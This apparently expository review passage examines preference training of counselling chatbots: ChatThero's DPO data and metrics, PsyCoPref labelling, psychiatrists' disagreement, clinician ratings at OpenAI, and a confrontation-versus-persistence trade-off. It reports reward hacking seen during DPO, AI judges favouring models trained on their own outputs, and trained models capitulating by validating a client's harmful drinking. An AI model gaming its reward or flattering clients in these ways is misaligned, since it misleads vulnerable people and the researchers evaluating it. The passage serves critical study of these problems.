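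The appendix contains blank ranking forms but no completed preference pair, though its sample conversations suggest what one could look like. One client says that smoking helps with stress and that earlier attempts to quit failed, then asks for suggestions. ChatThero replies that this is understandable and asks what made quitting hard before. To another reluctant smoker, GPT-4o suggests brisk walks, yoga, a workout, deep breathing and an enjoyable hobby. If both replies had answered the first client, they would form a preference pair. A rater thinking of motivational interviewing would probably prefer the question, while one who cared most about concreteness might prefer the list of suggestions, which the client did ask for.

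Most of the 18 strategies are suggestions, such as hobbies, a daily routine, journaling, a gratitude journal, a vision board and volunteering. One of the few exceptions is pointing out the client's strengths, which is close to an affirmation in MI. Wang and colleagues wanted DPO to teach the model when to probe, affirm, plan or change strategy, but the model may learn more about which advice to give from rankings of replies built from this list. MITI raters may code such advice as Persuade.

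The candidates may not have been on-policy either. The appendix describes a role-play as a source of DPO data, and in it GPT-4o plays the doctor and receives a strategy to use. If the candidates came from this role-play, the labels corrected GPT-4o's mistakes rather than the SFT model's.

The preferences based on these criteria reflect the quality of the replies, although Wang and colleagues measured success by whether the client's motivation and confidence rose. The ranking form mentions the strategy's effectiveness, but the ranker had to judge that from the reply and its context. Training therefore did not directly reward changing a client's mind, which removes one incentive to manipulate. However, honesty was not a separate criterion, so a false statistic could still win a comparison by sounding concrete and clinically relevant.

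### How the simulated clients responded

The table gives average motivation and confidence at the end of the conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Clients | ChatThero | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.0 / 4.1 | 5.0 / 3.9 | 4.9 / 3.8 |
| Medium | 4.2 / 3.4 | 2.8 / 1.8 | 2.4 / 1.4 |
| Hard | 4.1 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.0 |

Easy clients finished fully motivated with almost any counsellor, so the difference between counsellors comes from clients who resisted. With ChatThero, more than 80% of the medium and hard conversations reached what Wang and colleagues counted as a satisfactory resolution within 36 turns.

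The headline result reported for ChatThero is a rise in clients' motivation from 2.39 to 4.10 and in their confidence from 1.52 to 3.19. The lower and higher scores may come from different models, rather than from the same clients before and after counselling. The higher scores match the final scores of hard clients in the table, and the ablation study, which compares the original Qwen model, the SFT version and the DPO version, presents the same gains of 1.71 and 1.67 points as improvements from further training. If so, 2.39 is the motivation that clients reached with a less trained model, and the figures don't show how motivated they were at the start.

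GPT-4o also rated the counsellors' side of the conversations, again from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT version | DPO version | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 4.33 | 4.81 | 4.85 | 4.68 |
| Empathy | 4.58 | 4.90 | 4.93 | 4.87 |
| Strategy appropriateness | 4.02 | 4.66 | 4.75 | 4.39 |
| Clinical relevance | 4.53 | 4.58 | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Behavioural realism | 4.24 | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.50 |

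SFT accounted for most of the improvement over the Qwen model. Strategy appropriateness, for instance, rose by 0.64 points with SFT and by another 0.09 with DPO. Scores were already close to 5 after SFT, which left little room for DPO to show an effect.

DPO seems to have made a larger difference to speed. Wang and colleagues report that the SFT version needed 48% of turns to reach the success threshold, while the DPO version needed 26%. If these are percentages of the session limit of about 60 turns, the number of turns needed fell from roughly 29 to 16.

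The quality ratings are a poor guide to the outcomes. GPT-4o scored 4.87 for empathy, just below ChatThero, yet its hard clients finished with a motivation of only 1.6. In the sample conversations, GPT-4o keeps proposing alternatives to smoking and the client keeps explaining why they won't work. When ChatThero's client is asked about goals, the client mentions wanting to be healthier, save money and stop smelling of smoke. This difference is one possible explanation for GPT-4o's poor result, and it fits motivational interviewing theory.

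ChatThero's training data may also explain its results. GPT-4o wrote both sides of the SFT conversations, from a prompt in which each solution moves from the client's doubts to an agreed approach. ChatThero may therefore have learned phrases that typically come just before a fictional client gives in. GPT-4o-mini, which played the client, could then have followed the same pattern and given in. We can't tell from the published results whether this happened or ChatThero counselled better.

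### A mislabelled column and two different 26 per cents

Two licensed physicians compared ChatThero's replies with other models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one. GPT-4o made similar comparisons. According to the caption, the results show how often each model beat the SFT version. If so, the untrained Qwen model beat it 85% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 66% of the time. That is hard to believe, because the SFT version has higher ratings than both, and GPT-4o is stronger than the untrained Qwen model.

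The figures make sense as the SFT version's wins against each model.

| Opponent | SFT version's wins, judged by GPT-4o | SFT version's wins, judged by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 62% |
| DPO version | 42.3% | 41% |

On this reading, the DPO version won about 58% of GPT-4o's comparisons with the SFT version, and 59% of the physicians' comparisons if they too had to pick a winner. Wang and colleagues follow the caption in their text and cite the DPO version "winning 42.3%" of comparisons as evidence that DPO helped. Taken literally, that would mean it lost more often than it won.

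A 59% win rate is a modest advantage, and by the usual statistical standard it takes about 120 comparisons to distinguish it from chance. Wang and colleagues report that the experts' ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's, but they don't give the agreement figures.

The claim about speed has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that ChatThero needed 26% fewer turns than GPT-5 with hard clients. That differs from needing 26% of the turns, since it means ChatThero needed 74% as many as GPT-5. The two claims could both be true if GPT-5 needed about 35% of the turns, but GPT-5 doesn't appear in any of the paper's tables. The abstract of *ChatThero* for a health workshop at NeurIPS 2025 gives the same 26% as an advantage over GPT-4o. The fall from 48% to 26% is more useful here because it compares the two stages of the same model.

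The workshop abstract also reports a 41.5% average gain in motivation. This matches the percentage difference between ChatThero's and GPT-4o's final scores, averaged over the three levels of difficulty (4.43 against 3.13), so it too compares two counsellors rather than a client's motivation before and after. The abstract gives the increase in confidence as 0.49%, but the same calculation gives 57%. The abstract also refers to a foundation for "immediate practical deployment", while the full paper warns against clinical use without extensive validation and expert supervision.

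### One model family as writer, labeller and judge

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour models trained on their answers. They trained copies of a small model on answers written by different large models, then had the large models judge the copies against each other. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the teachers, the bias score was 23.6%, which would result if each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%.

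The bias was much smaller when the judges supplied only preference labels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on human-written answers, sampled pairs of replies from it, and had each large model label the pairs for DPO. The bias score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to a split of about 53% to 47%. The bias also depended on which teachers they compared, and was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 even after SFT.

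Style explains part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, and prompting a judge to correct for the bias did not help. The effect was generally stronger on subjective questions such as writing than on mathematics. This suggests the bias could be a problem in counselling, although Li and colleagues tested general requests, not therapy conversations.

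GPT-4o generated ChatThero's SFT data and also ranked its DPO replies. The SFT data shouldn't distort the comparison between the two versions of ChatThero much, because both were trained on it. The DPO rankings could bias the comparison, because they trained the model towards the kind of reply GPT-4o ranked highly. Even a small bias could account for a gain of 0.03 in empathy.

The leakage should matter most when GPT-4o compares ChatThero with models that did not learn from it, such as Qwen and Llama. Here the physicians provide some reassurance. They preferred the SFT version to those models even more often than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o's taste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (The next section examines how reliable AI judges and clinicians are as labellers.)

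The motivation scores have no such check. GPT-4o scored the change in clients played by GPT-4o-mini, while the physicians compared the counsellors. A simulated client might also respond more warmly to prose that resembles the writing of its own model family. This is only a suspicion, because Li and colleagues studied models as judges, not as clients. Developers could test it by having an unrelated model play the clients and people score their motivation.

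### Is quick commitment a good target?

Treating fewer turns as better makes sense for a service with few counsellors and long waiting lists. Some clients attend only once, and a counsellor who never makes a plan with them has not helped them much.

In MI, however, commitment comes late. *Motivational Interviewing for Workers with Disabling Musculoskeletal Disorders* describes four processes: engaging the client, focusing on an agenda, evoking the client's own reasons for change, and planning, which includes developing commitment. A counsellor who moves to planning too soon may get a promise from a client who has not yet worked out why they want to keep it.

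Clients' statements of commitment are not always informative either. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* describes a system for coding client language that gives "I swear I will never use marijuana" as an example of such a statement. People say such things for many reasons, including politeness and a wish to end the conversation. ChatThero's sample client ends by thanking the system and saying they feel more motivated and ready to act.

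*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and were not seeking treatment. Commitment language was not associated with outcomes. The adolescents rarely said that they did not want to change, or could not, but such statements strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. If this holds more widely, a counsellor should worry less about how soon a client promises to stop and more about whether unspoken doubts remain. A measure based on turns does not reflect the value of taking time to hear those doubts.

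Some evidence does support ending a session with a specific plan, as ChatThero does. *Developing a brief motivational intervention for young adults admitted with alcohol intoxication* cites a study in which good-quality change plans were associated with better outcomes, regardless of how ready clients had been to change beforehand. This finding concerns the quality of the plan, however, not how quickly the client agreed to it.

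Readiness can also fade. *Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors* reports that people often move back and forth between stages of readiness. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, added stressors caused more setbacks, and hard clients lost some of their gains between sessions. Counting the turns until a client first crosses the threshold misses those losses. Because the simulation runs over several visits, it could instead measure whether the client is still above the threshold after the next bad week.

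## Who should label the preferences: an AI judge or clinicians?

An AI judge can label tens of thousands of preference pairs about everyday problems, and therapists agree with most of its choices. Much less evidence supports its labels when the client is suicidal or psychotic. Clinicians could label such cases instead, but in one careful study three psychiatrists often disagreed about them.

### GPT-4o as labeller

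GPT-4o, which ranked ChatThero's replies, also labelled PsyCoPref, a dataset that Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) describe in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. They gathered 26,483 client statements, each about a paragraph long, from existing counselling datasets. For each statement, four models drawn at random from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles that the researchers wrote with experts in social work and psychiatry. The four basic principles are empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three are encouraging clients to explore their own thoughts, supporting their autonomy, and suiting the reply to how ready they are to change. The scores rate the quality of each reply, mostly on principles that an MI counsellor would recognise.

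Zhang and colleagues averaged the seven scores and made a preference pair whenever the averages of two replies to the same statement differed by at least one point. Each statement had four replies, which can be paired in six ways, so the 23,192 training statements could have produced about 139,000 pairs. The one-point rule kept 34,329, about a quarter.

A plain average gives avoiding harm only a seventh of the weight. Suppose one reply scores 1 on avoiding harm and 5 on everything else, while another scores 5 on avoiding harm and 3 on everything else. The harmful reply is preferred because it averages 4.4 against 3.3, and the gap is large enough for the two to become a training pair. GPT-4o may rarely give such lopsided scores, but the method doesn't prevent them. The principles also leave out honesty, as do ChatThero's ranking criteria.

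Two professional therapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One chose the same reply as GPT-4o in 184 cases and the other in 170. If neither could declare a tie, these figures imply that both agreed with GPT-4o on 164 pairs and both disagreed with it on 10. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers commonly rescale agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On that scale, 87% becomes a respectable 0.74.

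Each therapist earned $1,500, or about $3 an item, for checking these pairs, comparing 200 more and scoring at least 100 replies. At that rate, paying one therapist to label every training pair would cost around $100,000. An AI judge that agrees with therapists about as often as they agree with each other is therefore attractive.

### What training on the labels did

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, on these pairs without first using SFT on counselling replies, so their results concern DPO alone, not SFT followed by DPO. They also tried iterative DPO, in which a reward model trained on PsyCoPref picked the best and worst of the model's eight new replies to each statement.

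GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies with its own. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No length limit | Told to match GPT-4o's length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Iterative DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

When replies were of similar length, ordinary DPO only matched GPT-4o, so its apparent lead depended on writing more. But length does not explain all of the models' improvement. Ordinary DPO still gained 31 percentage points under the length limit, compared with 44 without it, and iterative DPO gained about 58 either way.

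In one example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, a client says that fear of making the wrong choice leaves them stuck. The trained model uses the extra length to ask nine questions and teach a three-step exercise in a single reply. A client could hardly answer nine questions at once, and a MITI rater would want to see more reflections. But the training and the tests both used single replies, so the model had no later turn in which to ask some of the questions. The therapists also found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's when there was no length limit.

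With ordinary DPO, the models' win rates also rose and then fell as training continued. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign of reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in what its training rewards. Training on the model's own replies gave steadier results.

### GPT-4o as labeller, opponent and judge

GPT-4o labelled the preferences, wrote the rival replies and judged the comparisons. It could favour its own replies, which would understate the trained model's success, or favour a model trained on its own preferences, which would overstate it. In their leakage experiments, Li and colleagues found a small bias when the judge had supplied only preference labels, so leakage alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 29% to 87%. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate model families to write, label and judge.

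As a further check, the therapists compared 200 pairs of replies from GPT-4o and the best trained model. They clearly preferred the trained model, which is good evidence that it had improved. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable evaluator, because it reached the same verdict as the therapists in 82.5% of cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4o preferred the trained model in about 82% of comparisons across the two length settings, so someone who always chose the trained model would have matched GPT-4o about as often.

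The results also provide little evidence about emergencies. Only 529 of the 26,483 statements (2%) fall under crisis and safety, a category that covers self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. The reported win rates in this category are consistent with just 65 test statements.

A win can also be misleading, as another example shows. A client describes becoming paranoid over the winter, fearing that relatives would kill her and refusing an ice cream because its wrapper looked suspicious. The replies from GPT-4o and the trained model both express sympathy and ask about other symptoms, but neither suggests a psychiatric assessment. The trained model's reply won because its empathy was more detailed. Zhang and colleagues intended such replies as drafts for a therapist to review, which makes the omission less serious. Even so, a psychiatrist might have rejected both replies, and a preference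 pair cannot record that.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user says that he is drinking more and that his wife wants him to cut back. A more guarded version mentions only that his after-work routine has become "elaborate" and that his wife has been giving him looks. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

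Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters and random error. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. The correlations for the eight factors ranged from 0.087, for boundaries and disclaimers, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores cancels out some of the error, but the reliability of those averages was only 0.22 to 0.56.

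Despite these numbers, the psychiatrists' scores were usually fairly close. They deviated from their shared average by about half a point, which is roughly what happens when two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3. But most replies scored fairly well, so the real differences between replies were small, and a one-point disagreement was enough to hide them.

Disagreement was greatest on replies about hallucinations (average deviation 0.602) and suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was lowest on ADHD (0.461) and also low on continued substance use (0.482). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst area. Although hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation, seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, which made up only a fifth of the dataset.

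### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, which may explain why their scores differed. Psychiatrist A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and scored it fairly generously if not. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe reply can still be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C stressed culture and the user's circumstances, which a chatbot usually cannot know, and therefore wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

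The gap was widest on boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. As a result, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means that two psychiatrists' scores for the same reply differed more, on average, than two scores picked at random from the full set.

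Jafari and colleagues argue that more calibration would not fix this, because the psychiatrists held different but defensible views of what a chatbot should do. They are probably partly right, but the rubric may also have contributed. It gives a 2 to a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 to one that clearly states the chatbot's role. A reply without that statement that sensibly recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. Psychiatrist A counted a referral as adequate boundary-setting, but C did not. Separate questions about disclaimers, diagnosis and referral might have reduced the disagreement.

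Jafari and colleagues' account of C's outlook also conflicts with their rubric, in which a 5 means no foreseeable harm. They say that C saw the replies as the most harmful, citing average scores of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood of harm. If C followed the rubric, C saw the replies as the least harmful and also the least empathetic, which is a coherent view but differs from the one they describe.

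Each of the three raters had a different clinical outlook, so it is hard to separate clinical philosophy from personal strictness. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we don't know how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues call the study an existence proof and ask others to repeat it with more experts.

### Why the therapists agreed and the psychiatrists did not

Differences in the replies compared help explain the gap between the two studies' headline figures. PsyCoPref's therapists saw only pairs that had passed the one-point filter, which removed many of the hard choices. The 20 models that wrote its replies ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, so some comparisons were probably one-sided. Jafari and colleagues kept every reply, and most came from strong models.

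Choosing between two replies also removes the effect of differences in strictness. Suppose one psychiatrist scores two replies 5 and 4, while another scores them 3 and 2. The two-point gap between the psychiatrists lowers the intraclass correlation, yet both prefer the first reply. Any disagreement of this kind in Jafari and colleagues' study would not harm a set of preference pairs. Some disagreement would remain, however, because Psychiatrist C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries and so would have had no preference on that factor in many pairs where Psychiatrist A had one.

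The subject matter also differed, since crisis statements were rare in PsyCoPref, whereas a third of Jafari and colleagues' prompts described severe problems. But clinicians can agree about crises when the questions are narrow enough. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations in which most of the users were at some risk of suicide. They filled in a 30-item form asking, for example, whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and received feedback between batches. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) similarly reports agreement of 0.64 to 0.82 on concrete features of a reply, such as whether it named the danger or gave a specific hotline.

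Even with the form, Bentley and colleagues' clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, most often with one choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared habits that outsiders do not. Clinicians can also agree on a checklist item only because the checklist was written to reflect one side of a dispute. If it requires a disclaimer and a response has none, psychiatrists A and C will both mark it as missing, but A may still think it unnecessary.

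Using the same form, four AI judges agreed well with the clinicians' consensus, with alphas of 0.77 to 0.82, but they missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that clinicians placed in the most harmful category. Agreement among several AI judges is not much reassurance either. In a medical test, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

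### Clinicians' ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest use of clinicians among these examples. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, including by writing ideal replies, rating the safety of different models' replies and advising on policy. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. There were 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm.

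OpenAI reports that its experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were desirable, this would be about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement on a simple two-way judgement, and it is lower than the agreement between PsyCoPref's therapists. It does not overturn the finding that the newer model was better, because a comparison over hundreds of replies can be reliable even when experts disagree about many of them. The disagreement would matter more if a single clinician's verdict became the training label for each reply.

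It is unclear whether that happened. OpenAI could have used the ideal replies for SFT and the ratings for preference training, but it does not say how it used either, or whether it used DPO. In its automated tests, the new model was 92% compliant with desired behaviour in difficult mental health conversations. That figure measures compliance with OpenAI's guide, which outside experts had reviewed. A clinician who disagreed with the guide could reach a different figure.

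OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists helped set policy for the short notes ChatGPT had begun to keep about earlier signs of danger. They advised on when to create the notes and how long the model should take them into account. OpenAI gives no agreement figures for that advice.

### What averaging does to a preference dataset

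When experts disagree, developers usually average their scores, take a majority vote or ask only one person about each pair. Jafari and colleagues object that an average of psychiatrist A's and psychiatrist C's scores matches neither one's standard. For example, boundary scores of 4 and 2 average to 3, which in the study's rubric means a mildly over-directive reply with a partial disclaimer, and neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way.

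Preference pairs also don't record how strongly each expert feels. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this can lead DPO to favour a reply that no group much wants. Their example uses long, short and medium summaries, but the same numbers could describe replies to a client in distress. Suppose three equally large groups of clinicians value three replies as follows:

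| Group | Refer the client at once | Do a little of both | Keep exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Engagement-minded | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The middling reply has the lowest average value, but when it is compared with either alternative, two of the three groups slightly prefer it and the third strongly prefers the alternative. Under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 50.3% of these comparisons, because even a strong preference can count for at most one win. If the three replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal DPO policy gives the middling reply 36% of the time, whereas a model trained on the average values would give it less than 2% of the time.

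With mixed groups like these, DPO ranks replies by how often they beat the other replies in the dataset, so the ranking depends on which other replies are included. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two. Even if clinicians' preferences stayed the same, a developer who added more bland replies could therefore change which of two good replies the model ranked higher.

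Average strength of feeling is a debatable goal in counselling, since it would give the most influence to whoever held the most extreme views. Jafari and colleagues did not train a model, so nobody has shown that their psychiatrists' disagreements would produce a worse counsellor. The worry is still reasonable, because disagreement is common even in general chat data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets and found real disagreement in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly over matters of taste such as length. Reward models trained in the usual way still predicted a clear winner for those pairs.

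### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to record who gave each label. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts also state their clinical outlook before they start. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits emergencies. This is harder for a general chatbot, whose next user may be in danger or just curious about coping strategies. Patients and carers might apply different standards. The next section looks at what patients prioritise.

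Some methods that use annotators' identities do not protect minority views. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On a general dataset with 227 annotators, this raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 39% to 44%. This weighting makes sense when dissenters are careless. If applied to the three psychiatrists, though, the method might treat C's strict view of disclaimers as error and give it little weight.

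Other methods try to represent the split. The reward models proposed in *Diverging Preferences* predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, and were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels are not enough to work out the average values in a table like the one above, which limits what DPO can do. Two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction. An exact correction needs a label from every group on every pair, and even then DPO can learn only from the pairs on which all the groups agree. To use the rest, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each group, which takes more resources and gives up the simplicity that made DPO appealing.

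Some developers have instead left out the skills that experts rated least consistently. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a CBT chatbot with GRPO, not DPO, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. They first had two CBT practitioners rate 11 skills. Agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.23 to 0.72, and they left the two least reliably rated skills out of the reward. After training, the practitioners' ratings of the remaining skills rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model received no direct reward for one of the omitted skills, guided discovery, a central part of CBT in which the therapist uses questions to help clients reach their own conclusions.

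Developers can also use disagreement to decide when to involve a person. Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or human review for the kinds of reply on which experts differ most. *RA-DPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to detecting sexist posts, using agreement among annotators to help decide which pairs to train on and when the model should decline to answer.

*MentalHospital* (2026) divides the work between clinicians and an AI evaluator of psychiatric consultations. Clinicians compare the evaluator's attempts only on cases where its confidence is low, and DPO then trains the evaluator on their choices. This uses clinicians' expensive time well if the evaluator's confidence is low on the cases that need their judgement. It may not be, since *Diverging Preferences* found that AI judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree. For replies about suicide, self-harm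 or psychosis, it would be safer to have several clinicians label every pair, regardless of the AI judge's confidence, and to record each clinician's label separately.

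## What does a counsellor lose when training rewards one quality or punishes one fault?

Preference labels that cover only part of what makes a reply good can produce a worse counsellor, even when the labellers agree completely. Chen and colleagues trained models to avoid one fault, confronting the client, and the models then kept less firmly to the subject of change. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, found that a model trained only for empathy did worse on safety than models trained for both. Each team started DPO from a general chat model without first fine-tuning it on counselling replies, so their results may not carry over to a model like ChatThero, which had learned to counsel before DPO began.

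### Staying on the subject without arguing

Chen and colleagues took their clients from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 motivational interviewing conversations transcribed from videos on YouTube and Vimeo. The sessions are demonstrations, sorted by the videos' titles and descriptions into 110 of good practice and 23 of bad. Ten experienced practitioners labelled what each speaker was doing. According to *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023), the good counsellors most often answered sustain talk with a reflection (37% of the time), while the bad ones mostly answered with information or advice (54%). In a later survey of six of the practitioners, five thought the conversations broadly resembled real sessions, and four thought the same of the clients' lines. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) adds that many of the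 sessions do not open with a client in acute distress, so they are a poor test of how a model handles a crisis.

Chen and colleagues found 452 places where a client had just voiced sustain talk, and had models write the counsellor's next reply. They kept 142 of these for testing, all on topics that did not appear in training. An AI judge scored the replies on two scales adapted from the MITI.

| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
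|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drops the question of change, or agrees that change is unnecessary | Argues, warns, moralises or gives orders |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the goal | Offers only generic empathy |
| 2 | Keeps the subject of change alive | Reflects the client's position accurately |
| 3 | Also opens a concrete next step | Reflects the underlying feeling or honours the client's freedom to choose |

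A reply that scores at least 2 on both attunement and persistence counts as rolling with resistance. A reply that reaches 2 only on attunement counts as capitulating, and one that reaches 2 only on persistence counts as confronting. Persistence is meant to measure direction rather than force, so a gentle question and a lecture can both score 3. AI judges at first disagreed about the boundary between drifting and persistence, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.33. It rose to 0.60 once the judge had to quote the words that kept the conversation on the subject.

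### Training against one fault at a time

The researchers built sets of preference pairs from the same pool of good replies, with a different fault in each set's rejected replies. In one pair, a client doesn't know where to begin. In the preferred reply, the counsellor says that this can feel overwhelming and asks what matters most to the client right now. In the rejected reply, the counsellor tells the client to set a quit date within a week or two and recommends an inpatient programme. Both replies score 3 for persistence, so the label rewards better attunement without favouring less persistence.

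One family of models wrote the scripted and synthetic replies, a second labelled them, and a third made blind comparisons of each trained model's replies with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means the two models did equally well, with ties counting as half a win. The table shows how often each original model committed each fault, and its win rates after training to avoid confrontation.

| Model | Confronted before training | Capitulated before training | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
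|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Persistence fell in all nine training runs, three for each model. It also fell when a different judge relabelled Qwen3's training data (persistence 0.41, attunement 0.58). Attunement rose for Qwen3 and Llama but not for Qwen2.5, even though Qwen2.5 confronted clients most and so had the most to correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain in attunement depends on how much of a model's confrontation served no purpose, but they leave the question open.

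Training against capitulation did little. Qwen3 scored 0.52 on persistence and 0.53 on attunement, both close to parity. The other two models also changed little, but they capitulated so rarely that their training sets contained only 20 and 47 pairs, too few to show that such training has no effect. Although the training was meant to stop models from giving in, Llama became slightly less persistent, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties.

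β affected the size of the trade. At 0.5, the setting behind the table, one Qwen3 run scored 0.38 on persistence and 0.61 on attunement. Lowering β to 0.3 gave the same figures. At 0.05, where the model could move furthest from the original, persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73. These comparisons used one run per setting, but the drop at 0.05 is too large to be an accident of the test questions. A developer who lowers β to get a warmer counsellor may also get one that lets the subject of drinking go.

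An early trial used only scripted bad replies, written by another model playing a flawed counsellor. Qwen3 learned to rank about 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its own replies barely changed (0.48 on persistence and 0.54 on attunement). Chen and colleagues say the model already avoided replies like the scripted ones, which fits how the DPO loss works, but they also say the training was too brief and gentle. Their later runs changed both the replies and the training settings, so it is unclear how much the scripts contributed to the failure.

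### How much persistence did the models lose?

The beer drinker from the first section is one of Chen and colleagues' test clients. The "good point" reply, which dropped the subject of binge drinking, came from Qwen3 after it was trained against confrontation. In another test, a client says that something is normal for university students. The original model asks whether the client has thought about the effects on health, relationships or schoolwork. The trained model says that it is fine not to be concerned, but good that they are talking about it. The judge scored the original reply 1 for attunement and the trained model's reply 3. The trained model's reply leaves the client more room but gives them less to think about.

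Average scores on the 0-to-3 scales barely changed. Qwen3's persistence stayed at 2.92, its attunement rose from 2.25 to 2.39, and about 85% of its replies rolled with resistance before and after training. The win rates show a consistent difference when the judge compared two replies side by side, but not its size. A win rate of 0.40 could mean that most replies became slightly softer.

The scores may also be too high. The judge gave the "good point" reply a 2 for persistence, which means the reply kept change under discussion. By the scale's wording, a reply that simply validates a harmful view of drinking should get a 0. If the judge often missed replies like this, the average scores would understate how often the counsellor gave in.

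Qwen3 changed mainly by becoming less directive. The share of its replies containing a phrase such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31% to 22%, while reflections and phrases granting permission became only slightly more common. Llama rarely used directive phrases to begin with. More of its replies contained reflections (66% compared with 54%), and its replies were 13% shorter.

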